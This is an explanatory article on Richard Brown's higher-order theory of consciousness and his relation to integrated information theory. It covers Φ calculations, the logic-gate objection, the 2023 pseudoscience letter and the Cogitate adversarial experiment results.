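# Richard Brown's criticism of integrated information theory

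## What is integrated information theory, and who is Richard Brown?

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. Consciousness here means any kind of experience, including dreams. A creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. According to IIT, an experience is identical to a certain kind of unified cause-and-effect structure in a physical system. A number called Φ (the Greek letter phi) measures how much consciousness the system has. The theory has committed supporters and fierce opponents. The philosopher Richard Brown, who defends a rival account, is one of its critics.

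Brown is a professor at LaGuardia Community College, part of the City University of New York (CUNY), and belongs to the master's program in cognitive neuroscience at the CUNY Graduate Center. He works on the philosophy of mind and the foundations of cognitive science. He writes a blog called *Philosophy Sucks!* and hosts *Consciousness Live!*, a series of recorded interviews with people who study consciousness. According to his curriculum vitae, he received his doctorate from the Graduate Center in 2008 and was a member of the NYU Consciousness Project, which the philosopher David Chalmers directed, from 2012 to 2017. It also lists a 2017 paper with the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux on emotional consciousness, and a 2018 paper with the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau on whether experience can occur without first-order representations, which are mental states about the world, such as a visual representation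 of red. Oxford University Press published his book, *Consciousness as Representing One's Mind*, in 2025.

The book defends a higher-order theory, on which a mental state is conscious when the mind represents itself as being in that state. On the usual version, a visual representation of red can guide behavior without any experience of red, which occurs only when the mind also represents itself as seeing red. There are several versions, including one of Brown's own. *Consciousness, Higher-Order Theories of* (Brown, 2019) sorts them partly by whether the two representations belong to a single mental state.

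Higher-order theorists therefore explain consciousness by what mental states represent and how they function, while Tononi explains it by the causal connections among the parts of a physical system, regardless of what those parts represent.

### From experience to physical systems

Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, begin with claims about experience, which they call axioms, and work out what a physical system would have to be like to match them. Most scientists who study consciousness instead begin with the brain and ask how its activity could give rise to experience. According to Tononi and Boly, their axioms should hold of every conceivable experience, and anyone should be able to confirm them by introspection. This is a stronger requirement than in mathematics, where an axiom can be a convenient assumption.

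The most basic axiom is that experience exists. Five others describe the essential features of experience. Each has a physical counterpart, which IIT's proponents call a postulate.

| Axiom | Claim about every experience | Requirement on the physical system |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | It exists for itself, from within | The system must have causes and effects within itself |
| Information | It is this specific experience | Its present state must pick out a specific past state and a specific next state |
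| Integration | It is a whole, not several separate experiences | It must do this as a whole, in a way that its separate parts cannot match |
| Exclusion | It contains what it contains, neither less nor more | It must consist of one definite set of units |
| Composition | It has parts, and relations among the parts | Subsets of its units must have causes and effects that can overlap |

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) set out the current version of the theory in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They illustrate its axioms with someone who wakes up and sees a white wall, a bed and their own body. The left and right sides of the scene appear together in a single experience (integration). The scene stops at the edge of the visual field, so it leaves out the wall behind the person's head (exclusion). To decide whether a feature counts as an axiom, they ask whether an experience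 without it is conceivable. They leave out the sense of self and the flow of time because people report experiences without them in meditation or under drugs.

Some axioms pass this test less easily than others. In *Integrated information theory*, a mostly sympathetic review, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) find the exclusion axiom reasonable but not obvious from introspection. This matters because much of what follows depends on exclusion.

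The step from the axioms to the physical requirements is also not a proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* gives the example of epiphenomenalists, philosophers who hold that conscious states have causes but no effects. They can agree that experience exists and still reject the requirement that a conscious system have causal power over itself. Albantakis and colleagues describe the step as an inference to a good explanation, so someone could accept all the axioms but prefer a different explanation of them.

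In the last step, Tononi and his colleagues identify the experience with the system's cause-and-effect structure, so every feature of how the experience feels should correspond to some feature of that structure. This is the boldest step because it goes beyond saying that a system meeting the requirements will produce consciousness, or that the two always go together.

### What Φ measures

Φ measures how far a system's causal powers exceed those of its parts taken separately. To calculate it, a researcher needs a table that gives, for every state the system could be in, the probability of each state that could come next. The table has to include states the system never enters in practice. The researcher then cuts connections between the parts, on paper, and works out how much difference the cut makes.

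In a much simplified version of the calculation, there are two units, A and B, each either 0 or 1. At every tick of a clock, each unit copies the other's previous value. If A is 1 and B is 0 now, A will be 0 and B will be 1 at the next tick. The present state determines both of the next values, which makes two bits.

Now cut the connection from A to B and let a coin toss supply B's input instead. A's next value is still certain, because the connection from B to A is intact. But the probability that B will be 1 has fallen from 1 to ½, and the loss is log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit. Cutting the connection from B to A costs 1 bit in the same way. The score is the smaller of the two losses:

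Loop: min(1, 1) = 1 bit

Suppose instead that A feeds B but nothing runs back from B to A. Cutting the connection from A to B still costs 1 bit. In the other direction there is no connection to cut, so the loss is zero:

One-way chain: min(1, 0) = 0 bits

The theory takes the smaller number even though A affects B in the chain. In *System Integrated Information*, Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022) explain that they cut one direction at a time because, if they cut both at once, the chain would lose one bit and look integrated. But B has no effect on A, so the two do not act as one system. The same reasoning gives zero to any feedforward system, in which signals never loop back. However large or clever such a system is, it can always be cut somewhere without losing anything.

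The formula in IIT 4.0 is more complex. When a researcher cuts a connection, the loss is

p × log₂(p ÷ q)

where p is the probability of the relevant next state in the intact system and q is its probability after the cut. For perfect copying, p is 1 and q is ½, which gives the 1 bit above. The extra p at the front penalizes unreliable connections: for a unit that copies correctly 90% of the time, the loss comes to about 0.76 bits. Researchers do a matching calculation for the past, asking how well the present state reveals what came before, and keep the smaller result. With more than two units they also have to compare every way of dividing up the system. They look for its weakest link, judging each loss against the largest loss that such a cut could cause.

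The formula is still changing. In *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025), a further refinement, the score is the minimum of a longer list of quantities.

### Why overlapping systems cannot all be conscious

Nearly any well-connected system contains many smaller systems that would also get a positive score. If all the neurons in a brain region form an integrated system, the same neurons minus one very probably form one too. Without a further rule, a single brain would contain an enormous number of slightly different conscious subjects.

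The exclusion rule prevents this. Among systems that share any units, only the one with the highest integration score is conscious, and IIT's proponents call that system a complex. Albantakis and colleagues give the example of a three-unit network in which one pair scores 0.17, all three units together score 0.13, and one member of the pair on its own scores 0.06. The pair has the highest score, so neither the trio nor the single unit has an experience of its own. Larger systems often score lower than a smaller system within them, because cutting off a loosely attached unit makes little difference to the whole, and that lowers the whole's score. Tononi and Boly expect to find consciousness mainly toward the back of the human cortex, because they think the densely interconnected network there is well suited to forming a large complex.

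Besides the axiom itself, their justification is the principle that "what exists is what exists the most". This is a substantial metaphysical claim, and it has the strange consequence, noted by Barrett and colleagues, that whether a system is conscious depends partly on matter outside it. If someone strengthened the third unit's connections until the trio scored higher than the pair, the pair would stop being conscious in its own right, even if nothing inside it had changed.

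IIT 4.0 uses an integration score, φₛ, to identify the complex, which is the system that is conscious. Short summaries often say that this is the system with the highest Φ, but Φ is a second number, which measures the amount of consciousness. To calculate it, researchers examine every subset of the complex's units, work out what they can infer from each one about the past and future of the others and how these causes and effects overlap, and add up the results. The pattern formed by the causes, effects and overlaps determines what the experience is like.

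*Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model* (McQueen, Durham and Müller, 2023) calculates Φ for the two-unit loop. Each unit fixes the other's past and next values, which counts as one item worth 1 bit, and each item brings a relation worth another bit, so the two units give a Φ of 4. The same loop had a Φ of 2 under IIT 2.0, so the number has little meaning apart from the version that produced it. The loop's Φ has stayed above zero from version 2.0 to version 4.0.

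### The features that draw criticism

Φ is calculated from causal connections, so it depends on a system's physical wiring and not on its behavior. Two machines could respond identically in every situation and still differ in Φ if one had loops and the other did not. Tononi and Boly embrace this result, holding that consciousness depends on a system's anatomy and physiology, not its intelligence, and that present-day computers could not be conscious even if they did everything people do. IIT therefore contradicts functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on what a system's states do, whatever the system is made of. Because Φ doesn't depend on behavior, the theory is also hard to check in the ordinary way, since the usual evidence that someone is conscious is something they say or do.

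Under the theory, very simple things can also be conscious. McQueen and colleagues describe the simplest case under IIT 4.0, a single unit whose output feeds back into its input. For example, a logic gate that flips its value at each time step would be conscious, provided it was not part of a larger complex. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in 2014 that Φ can be very large for regular networks of logic gates that do nothing interesting, and Barrett and colleagues accept that Φ grows without limit as a grid of inactive gates gets bigger.

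They reply that such a grid would have only a minimal experience, something like an empty space in which nothing ever happens. They also suggest the word "proto-consciousness" for the tiny complexes that, according to IIT, fill most of the universe. An idle grid of logic gates would still have an experience, and they make this result less extravagant only by loosening the link between Φ and the amount of consciousness, which Albantakis and colleagues state as part of the theory.

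Finally, nobody can compute Φ for a real brain, partly because brains are so large. According to *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (2026), the computation needed to find the weakest link grows with the factorial of the number of units. The factorial is about 3.6 million for ten units and more than two quintillion for twenty, and a human brain has tens of billions of neurons. The second stage of the calculation also grows quickly. McQueen and colleagues cite a five-unit network with more than 13,000 relations.

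Barrett and colleagues argue that Φ is not well defined for a brain, so a faster computer would not be enough to calculate it. The formula applies only if the probabilities of a system's next state depend on its present state alone. In the models of the brain that researchers normally use, they also depend on earlier states. The formula also requires units with a limited number of distinct states, whereas quantities such as a neuron's voltage vary continuously.

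Researchers who want to test IIT on people therefore use substitutes for Φ. The most successful is the perturbational complexity index. An experimenter stimulates the brain with a magnetic pulse and records how varied the electrical response is across the scalp. The index is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anesthesia than in wakefulness, as IIT predicts, and clinicians have used it to assess unresponsive patients. Barrett and colleagues consider this a real achievement of the research program, but they insist that the index is a proxy for Φ, not an approximation to it, because no one knows how far the two might diverge. They add that the results also fit weaker versions of IIT and arguably some rival theories.

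## What does Brown object to in the theory?

There is little record of Brown's own objections to IIT. The closest thing to a direct statement is *Opportunities and challenges for a maturing science of consciousness* (Michel, Beck and colleagues, 2019), a comment he published with 57 other researchers in February 2019. They don't name IIT, but they warn against "mysterious and untestable claims". Their example is the panpsychist view that a set of inactive logic gates could be conscious. (Panpsychists hold that even very simple things have some consciousness.) It is reasonable to infer that the example refers to IIT, because IIT has this consequence.

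The argument is mostly about money. Research funds are limited, private foundations are becoming more important to the field, and the popular media favor dramatic ideas over tested ones. The signatories conclude that funders should be careful about backing attempts at a complete theory that nobody can test soon, and that medical usefulness should count in a theory's favor. They object to one of IIT's consequences, but don't dispute its axioms or the identity between experience and causal structure. They also don't argue that IIT is false, and Michel and colleagues concede that claims which look farfetched at first may turn out to be plausible. Their premises don't come from Brown's theory, since Ned Block, a leading critic of higher-order theories, also signed.

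### Aaronson's grid

Scott Aaronson had already made a stronger argument from logic gates in 2014, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*. He was willing to let thermostats have a small Φ, but he insisted that only systems that seem conscious should have a large one. He argued that the theory doesn't meet this requirement, because a big enough circuit for correcting errors in data would have a far larger Φ than a brain.

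Tononi sent a 14-page reply, which Aaronson published and discussed in a second post, *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepted the result and offered an even simpler case, a flat square grid of identical gates, each connected to its neighbors. The easiest way to split a grid of n gates in half is to cut straight across it, which severs about √n connections. In the version of Φ that Aaronson was using, Φ therefore grows roughly as √n. A grid of 10,000 gates has about 100 connections along the cut, and a grid of a million has about 1,000, so a large enough grid would have a higher Φ than any brain.

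Tononi's reply is titled *Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider*. Someone staring at a blank wall still experiences a space in which every spot is next to other spots, and Tononi thinks a grid has the right structure for that kind of experience. He sees no reason to trust the intuition that a grid experiences nothing.

Aaronson needs the intuition that idle gates aren't conscious, because he tests the theory against cases where people already agree about what is conscious. The 2019 comment instead assumes that IIT's claim about the gates is untestable. These premises conflict, because if people know that idle gates aren't conscious, IIT has failed a test. Brown also has little reason to reject a theory for being strange, since Brown (2012), in *The Brain and its States*, calls his own theory counterintuitive and says it may be right anyway.

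McQueen (2018), in *Illusionist Integrated Information Theory*, calls IIT promising but argues that the grid worsens the "hard problem" of explaining why physical processes come with experience at all.

The philosopher Adam Pautz (2018) has a separate complaint. He asks what it means for one system to have a greater amount of consciousness than another, though he doesn't argue that IIT is false. In everyday speech, "more conscious" could mean more alert, or having a more detailed or more intense experience. Suppose one person has a severe headache in a dark room and another is calmly watching a busy street. The first has the more intense experience and the second the more detailed one, and it is hard to say who has more consciousness overall. Their Φ values would rank them, but nobody can check the ranking without knowing what "amount of consciousness" means. In a short note from 2015, Pautz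 concluded that IIT is too obscure to evaluate.

If Pautz is right, "more conscious than a human" has no clear meaning, and Aaronson's example loses some of its force. IIT would still imply that the grid has some kind of experience, the claim that the 2019 comment calls untestable.

### The theory Brown argues from

According to Brown's theory, HOROR (higher-order representation of a representation), to experience red is to represent oneself as having a visual representation of red. Closer To Truth's *Brown's "HOROR" Higher-Order Representationalism* quotes his 2015 formulation of what such a state represents: "I, myself, am having this visual representation of red." The "I" is meant to explain why the experience seems to belong to someone, and the rest explains why it is an experience of red and not of blue or the sound of a trumpet. One can infer from HOROR that a grid of identical gates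 has no experience, however high its Φ, if it represents nothing about itself. This is a reason to deny that the grid is conscious even if one doesn't find the idea absurd.

In the philosopher David Rosenthal's traditional version of the higher-order theory, the higher-order state makes a first-order state conscious. Block objected that the higher-order state could occur without the first-order state. A person might represent themselves as seeing red when they have no visual representation of red, and then the higher-order state has nothing to make conscious. Brown responds by dropping the relation between the two states. He holds that the higher-order representation is itself the experience, so the person experiences red whether or not the first-order state exists. They don't have to notice the higher-order representation, since noticing it would require a third-order one.

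Brown thinks a first-order representation of red can explain how a person detects red things, but he doesn't see why it would make the experience seem to be theirs. Representing oneself as seeing red would explain that. He also points out that an orchestra sounds different to someone who has learned what a bass clarinet is. If a new concept can change an experience, perhaps concepts produce experience. Brown admits that learning the concept may just change the first-order representation of the sound, so he relies more on experiments.

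### Experience without a matching first-order state

In 2011 Dobromir Rahnev and other members of Hakwan Lau's laboratory showed people either a striped pattern or visual noise, sometimes where they were paying attention and sometimes elsewhere. They adjusted the contrast until people did equally well in both places. Their measure of performance was d′ (d-prime), which separates the ability to tell a pattern from noise from a general readiness to answer "yes":

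d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A hit is a "yes" when the pattern is there, and a false alarm is a "yes" when it isn't. The function z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. With invented numbers, a person might score 69% hits and 31% false alarms where they are attending, and 84% and 50% where they aren't:

Attended: 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1

Unattended: 1 − 0 = 1

This person is equally good at the task in both places but says "yes" more often in the unattended one.

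Brown reports that the experimenters found this pattern. In another task, people judged which way the stripes tilted. They rated the unattended stripes as more visible, though they were no better at judging their tilt. Brain scans showed no difference between the conditions in the level of activity in early visual areas. Brown concludes that experience can differ when first-order representations don't.

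Block responds that people may have been readier to say "yes" without seeing anything differently. This is hard to rule out because a simple change in willingness to answer "yes" would also produce the invented numbers. Brown, Lau and LeDoux, in *Understanding the Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness* (2019), reply that a biased strategy should go away with training, but the effect persisted even when people received extensive feedback. It also persisted when the experimenters paid people for better performance. These controls make a deliberate strategy unlikely, but they might not remove an involuntary bias.

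Even if Brown reads the results correctly, they show a difference in experience without a measured difference in first-order representations, not experience without any first-order representation. As evidence for the latter, Brown and Lau cite a rare form of Charles Bonnet syndrome. Some people with extensive damage to the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, report vivid visual hallucinations. Brown accepts that other visual areas might supply the first-order representations in these patients. In their 2019 paper, Brown and colleagues still list as an open question whether normal experience can occur without first-order activity.

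### Self-representation, and the front and back of the brain

IIT and Brown's theory, HOROR, both start from the idea that an experience exists for the one who has it, which is IIT's axiom of intrinsicality. Brown explains this feature by saying that the mind represents itself. He could therefore accept the axiom but reject the physical requirement that Tononi attaches to it, because under HOROR a loop of cause and effect doesn't make anything seem a certain way to anyone. This objection would apply early in Tononi's argument.

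IIT's proponents could reply by citing the reports of experience without a sense of self that led them to leave the self out of their axioms. If every experience includes a representation of oneself, such reports need explaining. Brown and colleagues say that critics read too much into the word "self". They mean a minimal, automatic kind of self-representation, usually unconscious, that someone who has lost all sense of being a person might still have. Their theory is therefore compatible with the reports, but this also means that the reports can't be used to test it.

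Brown's evidence about unconscious perception counts less against IIT than against some other rivals. People with blindsight, a condition that follows damage to the visual cortex, deny seeing objects but can guess what they are at rates far above chance. This is a problem for anyone who thinks a visual representation is enough for experience. Tononi doesn't, and could say the processing behind the guesses takes place outside the complex. The main targets in the 2019 paper are global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and theories that locate consciousness in feedback loops within sensory areas. IIT doesn't appear in the paper's table of rival theories.

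The two theories also place experience in different parts of the brain. Brown suggested in 2012 that experience may be activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, toward the front of the brain, while Tononi and Boly expect to find it mainly at the back of the cortex. Brown's evidence included studies in which researchers disrupted the prefrontal area with magnetic pulses. As he described the studies at the time, people reported seeing nothing but still did well on the task. In 2019 Brown and colleagues made the weaker claim that such disruption can change subjective aspects of perception.

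The neuroscientist Rafi Malach pointed out that frontal areas involved in introspection go relatively quiet when people are absorbed in what they are watching, though their experience is vivid. Brown answers that these are different frontal areas, and that ordinary experience doesn't require introspection. Other critics note that some studies found no prefrontal difference when people didn't have to report what they saw. Brown and colleagues reply that more sensitive methods did find one. Critics also note that some prefrontal activity drops during dreams. Brown and colleagues reply that prefrontal neurons encode information in too complex a way for the overall level of activity to show how conscious someone is. That may well be true, but it makes the prefrontal hypothesis harder to refute with a brain scan.

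Neither theory depends entirely on where its supporters locate consciousness in the brain. Brown and colleagues say that higher-order theory isn't specifically about the prefrontal cortex, and that the higher-order network might extend farther back, into the parietal and temporal lobes. If experiments showed that the prefrontal cortex is unnecessary, Brown would have to give up his 2012 suggestion but could keep HOROR. Tononi and Boly base their expectation on anatomy, not on a calculation of Φ. Almost no discovery about location would therefore settle the disagreement about self-representation.

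### How simple can self-representation be?

Brown's own theory, HOROR, faces a version of the logic-gate problem. Tomasik (2014), who writes about the moral importance of simple minds, asks why self-reflection should be so special and whether very simple kinds of it count. A thermostat could have two memory cells, one that records the temperature and one that records that the first is storing a reading. In a weak sense, it would represent one of its own representations. If that is enough for experience, HOROR implies that the thermostat is conscious, which is about as strange as IIT's conscious logic gates.

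Brown can say that the second cell is the wrong kind of representation. In the 2015 passage that Closer To Truth quotes, the higher-order state resembles a thought, in that it is an assertion about oneself and doesn't seem to result from inference. The thermostat has no concept of itself or of seeing, so it would not meet this description.

Critics have long complained that higher-order theory requires thoughts too sophisticated for infants and many animals. Brown and colleagues respond that the requirements are considerably lower than people assume, and some higher-order theorists doubt that concepts are necessary at all. In comparing theories, Brown and colleagues classify HOROR as involving conceptual processing but say it is "not clear" whether it requires complex thoughts. If the theory requires less, it is easier to count a monkey or a baby as conscious but harder to exclude a slightly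 more elaborate thermostat. They leave the cases of infants, animals and robots open. Brown also allows that consciousness may require something biological, which would rule out the thermostat whatever it represents, but he leaves that question to future research.

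## What part did Brown play in the 2023 pseudoscience dispute?

Brown had almost no public part in it. In September 2023, 124 researchers signed a letter calling IIT pseudoscience. Brown did not sign it (the Simon Brown who did is someone else), and he has made no known public comment on it. The lack of a signature doesn't show whether he disagreed with the letter or was never invited to sign.

Brown was close to the people involved, though. Two of the letter's ten drafters, Hakwan Lau and Joseph LeDoux, had written papers with him. He had also interviewed the leaders of the experiment that set off the dispute, and its results mattered for his own theory as well as for IIT.

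### How the letter came about

The Cogitate Consortium ran the experiment. Its members began planning in 2018, according to Zimmer (2025) in *The New York Times*. They wanted to try an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree in advance on experiments and what each theory predicts. They chose IIT and global workspace theory. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* that both theories are prominent in consciousness research.

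Tononi and Stanislas Dehaene, the chief architect of global workspace theory, both took part, and both are co-authors of *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023). They disagree about what consciousness is for. Dehaene thinks the brain broadcasts information so that it can make decisions and learn, which gives the prefrontal cortex a central role. He said of IIT, "I don't believe in purified consciousness" (Quanta Magazine, *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved*, 2023).

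In July 2021, two years before the letter, Brown hosted a conversation with Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts, three leaders of the project to test IIT. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' announcement, *Richard Brown Discussion* (2021), describes the experiment but attributes no view of IIT to him. He was interested in the test, but hosting the conversation didn't commit him to either side.

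The consortium presented its first results in New York in June 2023, and neither theory won. The same evening, David Chalmers won a 1998 bet against the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who had wagered that someone would find a specific signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. The neuroscientist Anil Seth wrote in Nautilus' *Finding the Neural Correlates to Consciousness Is Still a Good Bet* that IIT had arguably done a little better than its rival, but that no reasonable person could say the results disproved the other theory.

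Other researchers thought the press was treating IIT as the winner. The Swedish magazine Forskning & Framsteg reports that the neuroscientist Megan Peters was frustrated to see only two of the dozens of theories mentioned, and angrier still to see IIT called "leading" or "well-established." Lau, her former mentor, began drafting a protest. He told the magazine that the problem had been building for a decade.

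### What the signatories argued

Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* reports that the letter appeared on 15 September on PsyArXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review. The philosophers who signed included Daniel Dennett and Patricia Churchland. Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023) reprints the letter's main passages.

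The signatories objected to what the experiments tested, not to how they were carried out. They said the experiments tested "some idiosyncratic predictions made by certain theorists" with no real logical connection to the core of IIT, so a success could not show that the theory was well established. This objection is reasonable because Tononi and Boly's expectation about the back of the cortex rests on anatomy. Finding the right activity there would support their reading of the anatomy more than it would support the identity between experience and causal structure.

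The signatories then said that, if IIT is right, an inactive grid of logic gates could be conscious, and brain organoids (small pieces of human brain tissue grown in a dish) and very early fetuses probably would be. They warned that such claims could affect the care of coma patients, stem cell research, the regulation of AI and the law on abortion. They said that the word "pseudoscience" should apply until the theory as a whole is testable, and that testing parts of it "trivially shared by many others or already known to be true" isn't enough. They didn't say that IIT lacked intellectual merit.

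Brown had agreed to some of this when he signed the 2019 comment. But that comment didn't name IIT, so his signature alone doesn't show that he accepted the 2023 conclusion.

### The fight over the word

Many of the letter's critics were not defending IIT. Chalmers said the theory had many problems, but that calling it pseudoscience was "like dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute." He thought policymakers would take the charge as an attack on all consciousness research. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel feared a "consciousness winter," a return to the decades when scientists could hardly mention the subject. In The Conversation's *Nobody knows how consciousness works*, the philosopher Tim Bayne wrote that there had always been quarrels in the field, but never one like this.

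These worries concern the letter's effects and would apply even if everything in it were true. Some readers thought they were misplaced. In the comments at Daily Nous, Garret Merriam argued that self-criticism earns science trust, so researchers who keep quiet about a bad theory damage their field more than those who criticize it. Neil Levy suspected that the reaction had more to do with which theories people favored than with concern for the field.

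Hoel also disputed the letter's facts. He checked the press coverage that the signatories cited and found that the articles presented IIT alongside other theories, without calling it dominant or well established. The disagreement is partly about the word "leading", which can mean either the best supported or the most discussed. IIT is clearly one of the most discussed theories, and even the *New Scientist* report on the letter, *Theory of consciousness branded 'pseudoscience' by neuroscientists* (Wilson, 2023), introduced it as one of the leading ones.

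Hoel replied to criticism of the theory's strange consequences by arguing that regulators already take the possibility of conscious organoids seriously, and that the idea of conscious plants is unpopular but not unscientific. He admitted that the grid was counterintuitive. He is right that an unpopular claim can still be scientific, but these claims seem hard to test because neither a plant nor an organoid can report an experience.

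The letter contains no definition of pseudoscience, as Blog of the APA's *In Defense of Scientifically and Philosophically Not Politically Critiquing Neurobiological Theories* (2023) points out. Lau supplied one afterwards, which *Elaboration of "leading theory of consciousness is pseudoscience"* reproduces. He counts a set of claims as pseudoscience if they meet three conditions:

- They are important and have far-reaching implications.
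- Science doesn't support them now and probably won't in the foreseeable future.
- People present them as already tested and established.

Lau compared IIT with the flat earth theory, which is clearly wrong but doesn't get articles in *Science* and *The New York Times*.

The last condition in Lau's definition concerns how people describe a theory, so IIT would stop being pseudoscience if its supporters and the press described it more modestly, even if the theory itself didn't change. If Hoel is right about the coverage, at least the press hadn't presented IIT as established in the first place. Under the letter's standard, IIT stays pseudoscience until someone can test it as a whole, however modestly people describe it.

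Seth objected that research on IIT was making progress even though nobody had tested its core claims. His example, collected with other posts from that month in Venugopal's *IIT flame war*, was the difference between an inactive neuron and an inactivated one. An inactive neuron is silent but could fire, while an inactivated one can't, for instance because an experimenter has disabled it. Φ depends on what a system's units could do as well as what they are doing, so disabling silent neurons could change a person's experience without changing any activity in the brain.

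Seth called this prediction striking but hard to test, because a person's speech depends on activity in their brain. If that activity really stayed the same, the person would go on saying the same things, so the experimenter would hear nothing about the change in experience.

Lau told Seth that the letter was meant to correct "untruthful promotion", not to review the scientific debate. That explains why the letter is so short, but it doesn't settle whether a theory that makes such predictions should be called pseudoscience.

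Some signatories, including Dennett and Keith Frankish, disagreed with IIT more fundamentally because they think that experience, in the sense that IIT tries to measure, is an illusion. McQueen argued at Daily Nous that this might be a reason to think IIT is false, but not to call it pseudoscience. Physicists who reject a rival interpretation of quantum mechanics don't usually say that its supporters have stopped doing science. Brown could not give Dennett's reason, since HOROR is a theory of what such experience is.

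Brian Odegaard, a psychologist at the University of Florida, explained in PAC Lab's *Consciousness letter* why he had signed. He stood by his signature "as of now" and hoped that people would become less rigid about their theories. He was encouraged by a recent conference where, as he remembered it, LeDoux had suggested that people may not need a higher-order representation to see motion. If LeDoux meant consciously seeing it, Brown would have to disagree, because according to HOROR the higher-order representation is the experience.

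### What the experiment found

The full results appeared in *Nature* on 30 April 2025. The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and made-up symbols that looked like letters. Each image stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and was always clearly visible. In each block of trials, participants watched for two targets, such as a particular face and a particular object. In that case the letters and symbols were irrelevant to the task, so the researchers could separate brain activity involved in seeing an image from activity involved in doing the task.

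A group of 120 participants had fMRI scans, which are good at showing where brain activity occurs. Another 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields and is better at showing when activity occurs. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. Neutral researchers collected and analyzed the data, and both sides had agreed beforehand on what would count as failure.

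| Question | IIT | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain carry information about the image? | Prediction: mainly at the back, and adding the front doesn't help. It passed. | Prediction: the prefrontal cortex carries it too. This held for the type of image, but there was little sign of its orientation. |
| How long does the activity last? | Prediction: as long as the image is visible. It passed, though information about orientation faded early. | Prediction: one burst when the image appears and another when it goes. The second burst was missing. |
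| Which areas synchronize? | Prediction: areas at the back, for as long as the image is visible. It failed. | Prediction: the front and the visual areas, briefly. It failed on the planned measure but passed on an exploratory one. |

To answer the first question, the researchers trained a computer program to work out from brain activity what a person was looking at. With electrode data, it distinguished faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy from the back of the brain and about 70% from the front, compared with 50% for guessing. It also identified which of three ways a face was turned with about 95% accuracy from the back, but did no better than chance from the front. With MEG data from the front, its accuracy at identifying the face's direction was 35%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, and even that may have been due to a signal leaking from farther back.

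Global workspace theory failed most clearly in its prediction of a second burst of prefrontal activity. In the planned analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern, though 123 of them responded when an image appeared. Ferrante and colleagues found the pattern in visual areas, so their methods could detect it. A later exploratory search found one prefrontal electrode with two bursts, both earlier than predicted.

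IIT passed the duration test, but only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the image was visible. Of the 53 that responded specifically to faces, 8 did.

The most direct challenge to IIT came from the third test. Tononi's side had predicted sustained, high-frequency synchrony between early visual areas and the areas that recognize faces and objects. The electrodes showed brief, low-frequency synchrony, most of which was explained by both areas reacting to the same image. This result is somewhat uncertain because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

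Ferrante and colleagues say that the mathematical core of either theory is difficult to test directly, and that theorists could respond to a bad result by changing their claims about the brain and keeping the core. This supports the letter's first complaint, but it applies equally to global workspace theory. It also applies to HOROR, which Brown could keep even if he gave up his claim about the prefrontal cortex. If an untested core were enough to make a theory pseudoscience, most theories of consciousness would be pseudoscience.

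The experiment also created a problem for Brown. Ferrante and colleagues cite his 2019 paper with Lau and LeDoux for a theory in which the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of visual experience, and they say their results challenge such theories. If the experience of a face turned to the left is a representation in the prefrontal cortex, activity there should carry information about which way the face is turned, but the researchers found hardly any.

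Brown and his colleagues could answer that the information is in patterns too fine for these methods to detect, since the study did not record from single neurons. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) similarly argues that the whole experiment's more important lesson is about the measurements, not the theories. More data may come from monkeys and mice, for which Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) describe a version of the experiment in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. According to FORRT's *IIT vs. GNWT and the meaning of evidence in consciousness science*, Axel Cleeremans and a colleague have also planned a similar project comparing higher-order theories with one another, which would bear more directly on Brown's theory.

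### Untestable in principle?

In March 2025, shortly before the *Nature* paper came out, critics of IIT followed up the letter with an article in *Nature Neuroscience*. Brown is not among its authors either. The critics argue that IIT's core claims are untestable even in principle. This goes further than the complaint about the Cogitate experiments, because it implies that better experiments would not help.

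The general problem is that Φ doesn't depend on behavior, which is also the starting point of the "unfolding argument" against the theory. Researchers therefore need another way to find out what a system experiences, one that doesn't assume IIT. Partha Mitra made the related point in the comments at Daily Nous that IIT gives a number for how conscious something is, but there is no independent measurement to compare it with.

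A supporter of IIT can reply that nobody has to test a theory in every case it covers. Researchers could test it on people whose reports they trust and, if it did well, extend it to organoids and logic gates. Physicists accept what general relativity implies about the inside of a black hole for much the same reason. Higher-order theorists need this kind of reasoning too, because nobody can ask a baby whether it represents its own mental states.

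The strength of this reply depends on how well IIT has done with people, and so far there is little evidence. The results from the perturbational complexity index also fit weaker versions of the theory, and the Cogitate experiments tested claims about brain areas. No result yet favors the full theory over a weaker one that says only that consciousness needs a well-connected brain. The critics therefore have good reason to say that the core of IIT is untested. It is harder to show that it could never be tested. The fact that nobody can ask a logic gate about its experiences doesn't prove this, since every theory of consciousness has to deal with systems that can't report.

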